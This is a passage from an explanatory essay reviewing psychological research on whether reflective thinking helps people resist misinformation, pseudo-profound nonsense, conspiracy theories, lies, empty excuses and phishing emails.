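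Other researchers have had mixed results. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a study in which prompts had no effect on American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters. It suggests that prompts may work less well for persuasive misinformation, or for people who often think misinformation is accurate. A reminder to consider accuracy would not help people who sincerely believe the false story. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes the usual effects as small to very small. The study therefore used a stronger prompt, which told participants directly to consider accuracy and that most Americans think it important to share only accurate content.

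### Teaching people what to look for

Unlike extra time or a reminder, psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, tries to teach people something new about how to spot a false story. It uses games or short videos to teach them to recognise common manipulation techniques, such as emotive language or a false choice between two extremes, before they meet them in the news.

Such training could just make people more suspicious of everything, as a re-examination of one earlier intervention found. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants to see whether inoculation generally has this effect. Inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to reject news in general.

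This is good evidence that teaching better cues can help, but it does not show that cues help more than thinking does. The inoculation experiments tested whether people could recognise unreliable or manipulative content, which is not quite the same as recognising false claims, because a true story can use manipulative language and a false one can be written in a neutral style. The training may also prompt people to consider accuracy and read more slowly, so its benefits may not come only from the cues.

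The researchers who have tested these methods are not neutral between them either. Pennycook and Rand helped develop accuracy prompts and produced the most favourable estimate of their effect. Van der Linden, who worked on the less favourable replication, had already published research on an inoculation game and also co-wrote the reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues. This does not make either result wrong, but it would be useful for a team with no stake in either method to test both.

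In principle, extra time should help most with implausible claims, and a reminder should help most with claims that a reader could judge but is not thinking about. Neither is likely to help with a false story that fits everything she knows. Bago and colleagues note that analytic thinking tends to bring people's judgments of new information into line with their existing beliefs. To reject such a story, she would need a new cue or an outside source.

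An experiment could separate the effect of thinking harder from the effect of knowing which cues to look for. It would train half of its participants to recognise manipulation and give half of each group a strict time limit. If trained people still did better than untrained people under the time limit, they would be recognising the cues without much deliberation. If the advantage disappeared, the training would depend on people having time to apply it.

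## Do reflective people see through profound-sounding nonsense?

People who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are less impressed by profound-sounding nonsense. If thinking protects people from deception at all, it should protect them here, because a reader can reject a meaningless sentence just by noticing that she can't say what it means. Keeping up with the news should make little difference, whereas she can reject a false headline only if she knows something that conflicts with it. It is less clear whether high scorers notice that the sentences are meaningless or are just harder to impress.

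### From an essay to a rating scale

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshit as speech meant to impress, by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, thinks he knows the truth and tries to lead people away from it. Frankfurt called his account rough, and thought any strict definition of such a loosely used word would be somewhat arbitrary.

Frankfurt wrote about the speaker. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) studied the audience, using an extreme kind of bullshit that they could produce in quantity. One example is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty," a grammatical sentence that a computer made by combining impressive words at random. Nobody would look for a meaning if the same words were jumbled, but the grammar makes it seem that somebody had something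 to say.

They took ten such sentences from two websites that generate them automatically. One site recombines words from tweets by Deepak Chopra, a popular author on alternative medicine. Participants read that the sentences came from "relevant websites", thought about what each might mean, and rated how profound it was from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). A person's average rating is their bullshit receptivity.

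In the first study, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Only 18% averaged below 2. CRT scores correlated with receptivity at −0.33, so if you picked two of these students at random, the one with the higher CRT score would give the lower average rating about 61% of the time.

The second study added ten of Chopra's real tweets, which the researchers had picked for their vagueness. Its 187 participants, from Mechanical Turk, rated the tweets slightly more profound than the computer-generated sentences (2.77 against 2.46), and their ratings of the two were strongly correlated (0.88). In this study and the two that followed, Pennycook and colleagues replaced the CRT with a longer set of reasoning problems. Like the CRT's questions, each problem has a tempting wrong answer, such as expecting a coin to land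 tails because it has just landed heads several times. People who scored higher on these problems tended to be less receptive to the statements (a correlation of −0.34). How much people said they enjoyed thinking did not reliably correlate with receptivity (−0.13).

### Reflection or vocabulary?

Numeracy seems unlikely to explain the link between the CRT and receptivity to profound-sounding nonsense. In the first study, numeracy correlated with receptivity at only −0.13, and controlling for it reduces the CRT's correlation only from −0.33 to about −0.31, though the numeracy test had just three questions and was unreliable. Meyer and colleagues also found that the CRT predicted a set of beliefs that included ratings of such nonsense better than a maths test did.

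Vocabulary is a stronger alternative explanation. Students who scored higher on a 12-word vocabulary test were less receptive to the nonsense, and this correlation (−0.37) was stronger than the CRT's. The correlations in the paper imply that the CRT's correlation falls to about −0.21 when vocabulary is held constant, and the vocabulary test's falls to about −0.27 when CRT scores are held constant. A better vocabulary test would probably reduce the CRT's correlation further, because a short, imprecise test leaves some of the effect of vocabulary uncontrolled.

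Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people who know exactly what words mean are more likely to notice when the words in a sentence don't fit together. Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024), in *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty*, found support for this among 213 people aged 24 to 78. Older adults did better than younger and middle-aged ones at rating nonsense and mundane sentences, and their larger vocabularies explained part of the difference. Older people also did better with headlines, despite usually having lower CRT scores. So knowledge may help people judge even sentences that contain no facts to check.

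### Two ways to be impressed

Pennycook and colleagues proposed two reasons why people might find nonsense profound. The first is a general readiness to accept things as true or meaningful. According to a view that goes back to Spinoza, people must briefly believe a statement to understand it, and rejecting it takes extra effort. They cite a classic demonstration of gullibility from 1949, in which the psychologist Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, copied from an astrology book, and told them it was based on a test they had taken. Every student accepted at least 8 of its 13 vague statements. Some people may start with an especially strong expectation that what they read will make sense.

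The other reason is that the reader fails to notice that the sentence is empty. She takes her confusion as a sign of depth rather than a flaw in the sentence. This failure affects only her ratings of nonsense, whereas a readiness to accept statements would raise her ratings of everything. In signal detection theory, a person who accepts statements readily has a low threshold, and one who misses the emptiness has poor sensitivity.

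To separate the two explanations, the third and fourth studies mixed the nonsense with motivational quotations that people conventionally consider profound, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain." The third also included mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention." If reflective people detect nonsense, they should rate only the nonsense lower than other people do, but if they are just hard to impress, they should rate the quotations lower too. Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for nonsense from their average for quotations, and called the difference bullshit sensitivity. This measure corresponds to discernment in the headline studies.

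The table shows how scores on the reflection tests correlated with each measure.

| | Participants | Nonsense | Quotations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (CRT) | 279 | −0.33 | | |
| Study 2 (reasoning problems) | 187 | −0.34 | | |
| Study 3 (reasoning problems) | 114 | −0.33 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| Study 4 (reasoning problems) | 232 | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

The correlations in the first column are consistent across the studies, but those in the last column, which matter more for detection, are not. In Study 3, a participant one standard deviation above average on the reasoning problems would typically rate the nonsense about 0.30 points lower and the quotations 0.08 points lower, which looks like detection. In Study 4, the drops were about 0.17 and 0.09. The drop for quotations was thus about half as large as the drop for nonsense, and the correlation with the difference between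 the two ratings was too small to distinguish from zero. Combining the two studies gives a correlation with the difference of about 0.14 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.25), compared with about −0.25 for ratings of nonsense alone. Reflective people do seem to detect nonsense, but the link is only a little over half as strong as ratings of nonsense alone suggest.

Pennycook and colleagues point out that some participants may have recognised Chopra's style. Among the 134 people in Study 4 who did not say they knew who he was, the correlation with the difference was 0.19 and statistically significant. The correlation might equally have risen by chance, since the groups overlap and neither is large.

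The mundane statements were less informative because nearly half of the participants gave every one of them the lowest rating, leaving little variation to explain. People who did badly on the reasoning problems rated these statements slightly higher (a correlation of −0.24), but this came almost entirely from 22 people who found them unusually profound. Without those 22, the correlation was −0.08. The same 22 were more impressed by the nonsense, and Pennycook and colleagues take them as evidence that some people find everything profound. A few may have been clicking through without reading, which would also explain their poor reasoning scores.

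There is good evidence that a general readiness to be impressed plays a part. People who were more impressed by nonsense also tended to be more impressed by the quotations, with correlations of 0.38 in Study 3 and 0.43 in Study 4. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio*, a study of political attitudes, found a correlation of 0.52 between ratings of nonsense and ratings of a set of statements that included the one about the wet person.

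### Later studies

Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues (2018), in *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, thought the problem might be the rating scale, because every point above 1 on the five-point scale expresses some degree of profundity. Someone who rates all the nonsense 2 and all the quotations 5 gets a sensitivity score of 3, despite finding the nonsense somewhat profound. Someone who correctly rates all the nonsense 1, but rates the quotations only 2, gets a score of 1 and so appears worse at detecting nonsense.

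Bainbridge and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that each statement was profound, with two options for agreeing and two for disagreeing. They used signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell nonsense from profound statements from their threshold for calling any statement profound. Across two studies with 297 participants, more intelligent people found the nonsense less profound, generally because they were better at distinguishing it from profound statements. This is firmer support for detection than the original studies provided. But the researchers used "intelligence" broadly, for a group of traits they expected to include both reasoning ability and performance on the CRT, so the result doesn't separate reflection from ability.

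They also measured apophenia, a tendency to see patterns or causal connections where none exist, which includes belief in the paranormal. People high in apophenia found the nonsense more profound. In the first study this was because they were worse at telling it from profound statements, but the second study was less conclusive. FORRT's entry *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, in an online atlas of replications, labels the outcome "mixed", citing the finding about apophenia. The finding about intelligence held up better than that label implies.

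The largest summary of the evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis by Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*. According to Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, it covers 46 experiments from 26 articles, with more than 13,600 participants, most of them in Canada and the United States. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence or numerical ability were less receptive to profound-sounding nonsense. The link was strongest for reflection, whereas in the Waterloo study it was slightly stronger for vocabulary. Dolan gives this ranking but not the pooled correlations, which would show how large the difference was.

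Sepúlveda-Páez and colleagues also found that people receptive to profound-sounding nonsense gave higher ratings to motivational quotations and mundane statements, and Dolan describes the link with quotations as one of the most robust. The link between reflection and receptivity is well established, but receptivity scores partly measure how easily a person is impressed by anything. A pooled correlation therefore cannot show how much of the link comes from noticing that a sentence is empty.

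### What if the sentences mean something?

All of this assumes that the sentences have no meaning to find. Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that a reader can find meaning in a sentence even if nobody meant anything by it. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting and kept thinking about it after he told her that a computer had produced it. Dalton explains that in Buddhism "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He did not defend every sentence. One about a "quantum soup" had no effect on him, and he could find no literal meaning in the one about hidden meaning and beauty, though he says the same of a line by the poet Kahlil Gibran.

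Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, replied that a sentence is bullshit because of how it was produced, not how readers interpret it. They agreed that some readers would find the sentences profound, and had assumed so from the start. They also offered further evidence that these readers are not the reflective ones. If the sentences rewarded careful thought, we would expect careful thinkers to rate them higher.

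The first part of the reply is open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about whether a statement's origin is what makes it bullshit. Cova argues in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* that accounts based on origin cannot deal with examples of bullshit that does track the truth. Even if the sentences are bullshit by definition, a person who rates one of them "fairly profound" has not necessarily made a mistake. Believing a false headline is an error because the reported event did not happen, but there is no comparable fact about how profound a sentence is. The quotations count as profound by convention, so a high sensitivity score partly measures agreement with conventional taste.

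The instructions also encouraged a generous reading by asking people to consider what each statement might mean. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that participants may naturally assume statements in a psychology study are supposed to mean something. A participant who gives an obscure sentence the benefit of the doubt may be trusting the researchers, which is usually reasonable.

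The second part of the reply is stronger because it concerns what careful readers do. Dalton would say these readers hadn't taken long enough, since he thinks a sentence like this needs minutes, hours or even months of contemplation. No experiment has given people months, but some have made them spend extra time on each sentence.

### Asking people to explain themselves

Most of the evidence that analytic thinking helps people reject bullshit was correlational, so Shane Littrell, a psychologist who had already studied bullshit receptivity, wanted to test the idea by experiment. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the bullshit blind spot* (2023) quotes him on an earlier study, in which the people most receptive to bullshit were very overconfident about their ability to detect it and thought they were better at it than average. This was true whether they judged the statements quickly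 or spent more time on them. Both intuition and reflection seemed to contribute to spotting nonsense and to falling for it.

Littrell then ran five experiments with Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*. Participants rated a set of statements, which always included genuine ones for comparison. They then explained in writing, in as much detail as they could, what each statement meant and why they had given it that rating, and rated it again.

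| Misleading material | Participants | Question | Did explaining it reduce ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-profound bullshit | 136 and 143 | How profound? | Yes |
| Scientific-sounding nonsense | 138 | How truthful? | No |
| False news headlines | 130 and 112 | How accurate? | No |

Writing an explanation made people less impressed by the pseudo-profound sentences. Dalton would expect the opposite if thinking about the sentences brought out a hidden meaning. Writing an explanation had no effect on people's ratings of nonsense written in scientific jargon or of false headlines.

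Littrell's explanation is that reflection helps only when people already know something about the subject or when the wording arouses suspicion. Trying to explain a statement is also more informative for some kinds of statement than for others. If a person can't say what a sentence about hidden meaning and beauty means, she has good reason to doubt it, because it uses ordinary words and she would expect to understand it. If she can't explain a sentence about physics, she learns very little, because she couldn't explain a real one either. She can explain a false headline, but understanding it doesn't tell her whether the event took place.

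Littrell's main result is consistent with the experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which reconsidering improved only the answers that people had given in a hurry. Littrell's participants could take their time from the start.

Ratings of the profound-sounding nonsense may have fallen because all the participants rated the statements twice, and being asked again led them to think their first ratings were too high. That can't easily explain the whole pattern, because repetition did not lower the ratings of scientific nonsense or headlines, although people may be more willing to change their minds about profundity than about truth. Kara-Yakoubian also doesn't say whether ratings of the genuine quotations fell. If they fell as much as ratings of the nonsense, the exercise made people harder to impress but no better at telling the two apart. The samples were also small, so the experiments could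 have missed modest benefits for headlines or scientific nonsense.

Littrell notes that other kinds of reflection might work better. Asking people to explain a rating encourages them to defend it, and he suggests instead asking them why a statement might be wrong or what evidence there is for it. He also used politically neutral material, so the experiments don't show whether reflection would help or hurt when people have a side to defend.

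### When an expert says it

Half of the participants in these experiments saw the statements without a source. The other half saw them attributed to an authority: the pseudo-profound sentences to famous political or cultural leaders, the scientific nonsense to famous scientists, and the false headlines to mainstream news outlets.

The attributions generally made the misleading statements more convincing, and reflection did little to reduce this effect for scientific nonsense and false headlines. Littrell called it unsettling that, in some cases, people found a false statement from an expert nearly as convincing as a true one from an anonymous source, even after writing their explanations.

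According to PsyPost's *The psychology of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2024), a summary of eight studies, people found nonsense more credible when it came from a scientist than when it came from a spiritual guru. This is arguably reasonable, since most people can't check a claim in physics, and a physicist's word is better evidence than a stranger's. Someone who thinks carefully about a statement she can't evaluate may well decide to trust the expert. If the statement is nonsense, her mistake is about the speaker, and thinking more about the statement won't correct it.

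### Conspiracy theories

Reflection is not worth much if it protects people only from badly made headlines and strings of buzzwords. Conspiracy theories are a useful further test of whether it protects them from more than that. They attribute important events to secret plots by powerful and malicious groups, and many of them come with elaborate arguments.

In *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022) pooled 145 samples from 64 articles and found a correlation of −0.19 between reflective thinking and belief in conspiracy theories (95% interval −0.21 to −0.17). If you picked two people at random, the more reflective one would believe less in conspiracy theories about 56% of the time. The link is weak but very consistent, with 94% of the estimates negative. When a study offered several suitable estimates, Yelbuz and colleagues used the weakest, but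 using the strongest changed the correlation only to −0.21.

There was no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results. Published and unpublished studies gave similar correlations, and small studies tended to show weaker links, whereas selective publication usually makes small studies show stronger ones. At least 52 of the samples came from a single project covering countries from Nepal to Nigeria, so this evidence is much less North American than the research on bullshit receptivity.

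The way researchers measured reflection and belief made some difference.

| | General belief in conspiracies | Belief in specific theories |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tests, such as the CRT | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| People's descriptions of their own thinking | −0.17 | −0.15 |

A CRT score reflects ability as well as a habit of checking, but people need no mathematics to say that they like to reason things out. These self-descriptions also predict lower belief, which suggests that ability is not the full explanation, although able people may describe themselves as more reflective too.

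These studies provide weaker evidence that reflective people judge conspiracy theories better. Scales of conspiracy belief generally list only conspiracy claims, with no true statements for comparison, so they can't distinguish a person who judges such claims well from one who believes very little. The fourth study by Pennycook and colleagues supports this concern. People who believed more in conspiracies rated nonsense as slightly more profound (0.17), but they rated genuine quotations higher by the same amount (0.17) and were no worse at telling the two apart (−0.03). They and people who are impressed by nonsense seem to share a readiness to accept things.

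The meta-analysis also does not show that reflection reduces conspiracy belief. Yelbuz and colleagues found only six experiments on the question and left them out because that was too few for a meaningful conclusion.

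## Does analytic thinking protect people from liars, scams and false excuses?

People who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are somewhat better at recognising fraudulent emails. There is no good evidence that they are better at telling when someone is lying to them, and people differ so little in this ability that a CRT score could predict little about it.

Some deceptions depend more on a pretext than on a false story about the world. A pretext is a false reason or identity that someone gives to get something the other person would otherwise refuse. The best-known experiment on how people respond to flimsy reasons took place at a photocopier.

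### The copier experiment

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people listen to the reasons others give them. An experimenter waited in a New York university library until someone was about to pay for copies, then asked to use the machine first. Of the 120 people approached, some heard only the request, some also heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, and the rest heard the request with "because I'm in a rush".

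The experimenter asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. If people consider the content of a reason, the empty reason should work no better than giving no reason. If they habitually agree to any request that comes with a reason, the empty reason should work as well as the real one. The table shows how many agreed.

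| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for large favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a familiar script, agreeing to a request because it comes with a reason, and consider the reason itself only when agreeing would take some effort. They called this mindlessness, though they conceded that participants might have been thinking about something else.

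Another of their experiments looks more like a modern scam. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Of the 10 secretaries who got it as an unsigned request, 9 (90%) sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 (60%) who got it in a less familiar form, signed or worded as a demand. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

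The copier result is also fragile. Nine of 15 people agreed to a small favour without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with an empty one, a difference of five people. The experimenter knew the hypothesis in half of the sessions. The claim about effort has even weaker support, according to the statistician Andrew Gelman's calculations in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, but the standard error of that figure is 19 points. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. Gelman criticises later writers, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for turning this into a general rule that almost any reason will do.

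### Later copier studies

Folkes tested the script idea in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) by varying the reason given. People at a copier were less likely to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so anyone following the script should have treated them alike. Two further copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That fits their own table, but it is a much weaker claim than the lesson most people have drawn from their study.

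Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, found only one published direct replication. In that study, an empty reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and a real one by 0.69, compared with 0.87 for small favours in the original, but the researchers had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Heino and colleagues also calculated effects for two looser replications. In one, the effect was 0.22 or 0.43, depending on which groups they included. In the other, it was 0.15 for small requests and 0.21 for large ones, the opposite of the original pattern. Reasons probably help people get small favours, but it isn't clear how often empty ones do.

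Even a solid result would not show that anyone was fooled. Letting a stranger copy five pages takes about a minute, and 60% of people agreed without hearing any reason. A person can notice that "because I have to make copies" is a silly reason and still decide they would rather be polite than argue. Similarly, a secretary who returns a pointless memo may assume that a colleague has a reason she doesn't know about.

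The more convincing excuse in the experiment, "because I'm in a rush", was presumably untrue, since the experimenter had been sitting in the library waiting for people to approach the machine. It raised agreement to large favours from 24% to 42%, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Thinking carefully about the words would not have exposed it, because people who really are in a rush say the same thing.

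### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have studied belief in lies more directly. In a typical experiment, some people tell the truth and others lie, often on video and about something of little consequence, and participants judge who is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

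The judges called 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones true, which in signal detection terms gives a truth sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.20 and a threshold of about −0.18. Average sensitivity for American news headlines was about six times as high. So people can barely tell liars from honest people, although they can tell false headlines from true ones fairly well.

People also differ very little in how well they detect lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that most individuals scored close to 54%. The best individual scored about 75%, no better than the luckiest guesser in a group that size would do, and experienced judges had no advantage over inexperienced ones. If most of the variation between people on such a test is luck, no trait, including analytic thinking, can correlate strongly with their scores.

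In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond give two possible reasons why people are poor at detecting lies. They may rely on the wrong signs, or there may be hardly any good signs to rely on. Across 153 samples, the more incompetent a speaker seemed, the more likely judges were to think he was lying (a correlation of 0.59). But using better signs would help only a little, because most of the behaviours researchers have examined have no connection with lying and the rest have a weak one. As examples of these weak signs, Moi and Shanks mention in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* (2015) that truthful people shift their posture less, look more pleasant, and refer more often to their own state of mind.

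### Belief as the starting point

The judges in these experiments knew that some of the speakers might be lying. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes that people rarely consider this possibility in ordinary life. In his account, they believe what others tell them until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a warning from somebody else, or a statement that conflicts with what they already know. Levine argues in IAI's *When to believe lies* that checking every statement would be an impossible burden, and that people can do without it because others are usually honest.

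Some evidence supports that last claim. Moi and Shanks cite a diary study in which students recorded about two lies a day, or one for every three social interactions, and other adults recorded about one a day. Since most interactions contain many statements, the great majority of statements must have been true. Being ready to believe people is an advantage when lies are that rare. If only one statement in ten were a lie, Bond and DePaulo's judges would be right about 60% of the time instead of 54%, although they would be no better at noticing lies.

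A listener with a truth sensitivity of 0.20 who expects 80% of statements to be true should believe everything she hears, because her impressions of the speaker are too unreliable to outweigh that expectation. The formula that gives the best threshold for judging headlines puts hers nearly seven standard deviations below the midpoint.

This calculation fits a rival theory, Street's adaptive lie detector account, at least as well. In that account, people have no default. They use whatever information they have, much as a Bayesian statistician would, and rely on what they know of the general situation when they have no good clue about the particular statement. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare the two theories and agree that they often predict the same behaviour. The theories differ over what happens in a listener's head before anything has made her suspicious. This is hard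 to observe, because asking her whether she believes someone raises the question of honesty.

### The case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes a more favourable view of human judgment in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if speakers could easily exploit their listeners, listening would do people more harm than good, and they would have evolved to stop. Communication has survived, so listeners must have ways of protecting themselves, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh any supporting arguments, and consider whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and whether the speaker has a reason to hide it. In his view, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and people lose more by rejecting true information than by accepting false information.

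Bond and DePaulo's figure of 54% is weak evidence against this argument, because the experiments remove almost all the information that Mercier thinks people use. The speaker is a stranger with no evident reason to lie, and a made-up story about a holiday is about as plausible as a true one. Mercier does not claim that people can read lies in a speaker's face, and Levine also thinks that what people say, in its context, is a better guide to whether they are lying than how they behave while saying it.

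Levine and Mercier disagree about whether people check what they are told without being prompted. Levine thinks a listener may never consider whether she is being deceived, while Mercier thinks she compares every message with her beliefs, mostly quickly and without effort. If Mercier is right, people who reflect little already have much of the protection they need, and analytic thinking should matter only when a message gets past the quick checks.

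Mercier also thinks that people who can't use their more sophisticated checks become more stubborn, because they fall back on rejecting whatever they don't already believe. This claim has less support, since hurried people in Sultan and colleagues' time-pressure experiment were not clearly more inclined to reject headlines overall. However, that experiment concerned news, and Mercier's theory covers all communication.

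### Does it help to think about whether someone is lying?

If the signs of lying are weak and people have wrong ideas about them, thinking hard might make people worse at spotting lies. Moi and Shanks describe five experiments in which Reinhard and colleagues tested this. In the first, participants watched videos of people describing real or invented internships. One group then spent three minutes thinking about who had lied, while another spent the time on a word puzzle. A third group had known from the start that some people might be lying and judged each video straight away. The puzzle group was the most accurate.

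Reinhard and colleagues explained this with unconscious thought theory, which holds that people can consciously consider only a few pieces of information at once but can unconsciously weigh many. In their last experiment, the distracted participants seemed to use five signs, four of which distinguished liars from truthful people. The other participants seemed to use two signs, neither of which helped tell them apart.

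Moi and Shanks tried to reproduce the effect. They showed each participant eight videos of people describing real or invented holidays, and mentioned lying only afterwards, so that all three groups watched in the same frame of mind. The first experiment had 116 participants.

| After the videos | Truth sensitivity (*d′*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judged immediately | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.16 |
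| Word puzzle for three minutes | −0.13 | −0.39 to 0.13 |
| Thought for three minutes | −0.26 | −0.50 to −0.01 |

The groups did not differ significantly, and overall they did slightly worse than chance. A second experiment, which brought the total to 226 people, found no significant difference either. Moi and Shanks also cite a meta-analysis that casts doubt on the wider theory. It covered 61 studies, mostly about choices such as which car to buy, and found that the benefit of distraction was close to zero (0.018 standard deviations) after correcting for selective publication.

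So there is little reason to think that people detect lies better by not thinking about them. Levine (2019) argues in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* that effortful, disciplined thought generally works better than intuition. Moi and Shanks's results do not support that either, since three minutes of thought brought no benefit, but their study was a weak test of the claim. Participants had to think about eight videos from memory, and they had no knowledge against which to check a stranger's holiday story.

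Levine's word "disciplined" is important because effort is wasted when people look for the wrong signs, such as whether someone looked away. People all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact and look nervous (Levine, 2018). In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel and colleagues (2020) add smiling, blinking and gestures to these supposed signs, and report that liars and truthful people do not differ in any of them. They also cite evidence that people with correct beliefs about the signs detect lies better when they are already distrustful.

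What people think about therefore seems to matter more than how long they think. Suppose an employee says he missed work because he was ill in bed. His manager will learn almost nothing from watching his face, but she may learn a good deal by remembering that he asked for the same day off a week earlier, or by asking which doctor he saw. Careful thought can help expose a lie that conflicts with known facts, much as it can help expose an implausible headline. But a liar can usually choose his story, and a sensible one avoids such conflicts.

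### Phishing emails

Phishing emails are fraudulent messages, often sent in the name of a well-known company, meant to get people to click a link or give away personal details. They are a better test of analytic thinking than holiday stories because they often contain mistakes and the reader can reread them.

In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 students and staff at a British university to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing, on a scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". The researchers had received most of the emails themselves. The three most accurate participants could win cash prizes. About half of the participants had only five minutes for the whole task, and the rest worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

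Among the 112 people with CRT scores, the correlation between those scores and truth sensitivity was 0.26. This is almost the same as in Pennycook and Rand's first headline study, but with so few people the true figure could be from about 0.1 to 0.4. Time pressure reduced truth sensitivity from 1.19 to 1.00. The table compares these results with those for headlines and lies. The *d′* for lies and the CRT gap for emails are approximate conversions from the published results.

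| | Average accuracy | Average *d′* | Gap between low and high CRT scorers | Loss under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, meta-analysis | 68% | 1.19 | 0.66 | – |
| Headlines, time-pressure experiment | 71% | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Emails, Jones and colleagues | 68% | 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Lies, Bond and DePaulo | 54% | 0.20 | – | – |

People judge phishing emails about as well as they judge headlines, and reflection and time seem to help about as much with both. Participants also made similar mistakes. Most fell for three phishing emails that copied the logos and layout of FedEx, Amazon and PayPal, and most wrongly suspected two genuine emails that looked unprofessional. They seem to have judged each email by how genuine it looked, which works only when scammers imitate real emails poorly.

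Jones and colleagues did not control for numeracy, intelligence or experience with computers, so the correlation may partly reflect ability or knowledge, as it may with headlines. Some of their other results fit poorly with a simple explanation based on effortful thinking. Working memory, which deliberate reasoning needs, had no correlation with truth sensitivity (0.01), and neither of two tests of the ability to suppress a distracting response reliably predicted it. The CRT may measure a willingness to check that these tests miss, or something else.

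Earlier research fits the result for time pressure but is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read emails carefully identified more of them as fraudulent than people who responded at first glance. That experiment included only phishing emails, so careful readers might have been more suspicious of everything. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, designed a 40-item task that also counts the genuine emails people wrongly suspect. Participants report both what they think of each email and what they would do with it. Kleitman and colleagues note that earlier findings about who falls for phishing had conflicted, partly because researchers had no standard way to measure susceptibility.

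### From emails to pretexts

Participants in the email experiment knew that they were looking for fraud. People reading their own email usually aren't looking for it, and according to Levine's theory they may never ask whether a message is genuine. A correlation between CRT scores and accuracy in the laboratory does not show whether reflective people are more likely to ask that question without being prompted.

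There is some reason to expect that analytic thinking protects people from deception. People taking the CRT are not warned that its questions are misleading, so those who do well have often doubted an answer without being prompted. But doubting another person is socially harder than doubting your own arithmetic, because questioning a colleague's excuse can embarrass you both. A reflective person may see through a pretext and still go along with it, as some people at the copier may have done. Experiments on pretexts would therefore need to record what people believed as well as whether they agreed, and the copier studies recorded only whether they agreed.

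The main result extends to written scams, according to one fairly small study, but not to judging whether a stranger is lying. Reflection probably helps people spot a false excuse when it conflicts with something they know, but does little when the excuse is an ordinary one, such as being in a rush. Much professional fraud also sounds ordinary. For example, a caller who claims to work for your bank's security department will say roughly what a real employee would say.

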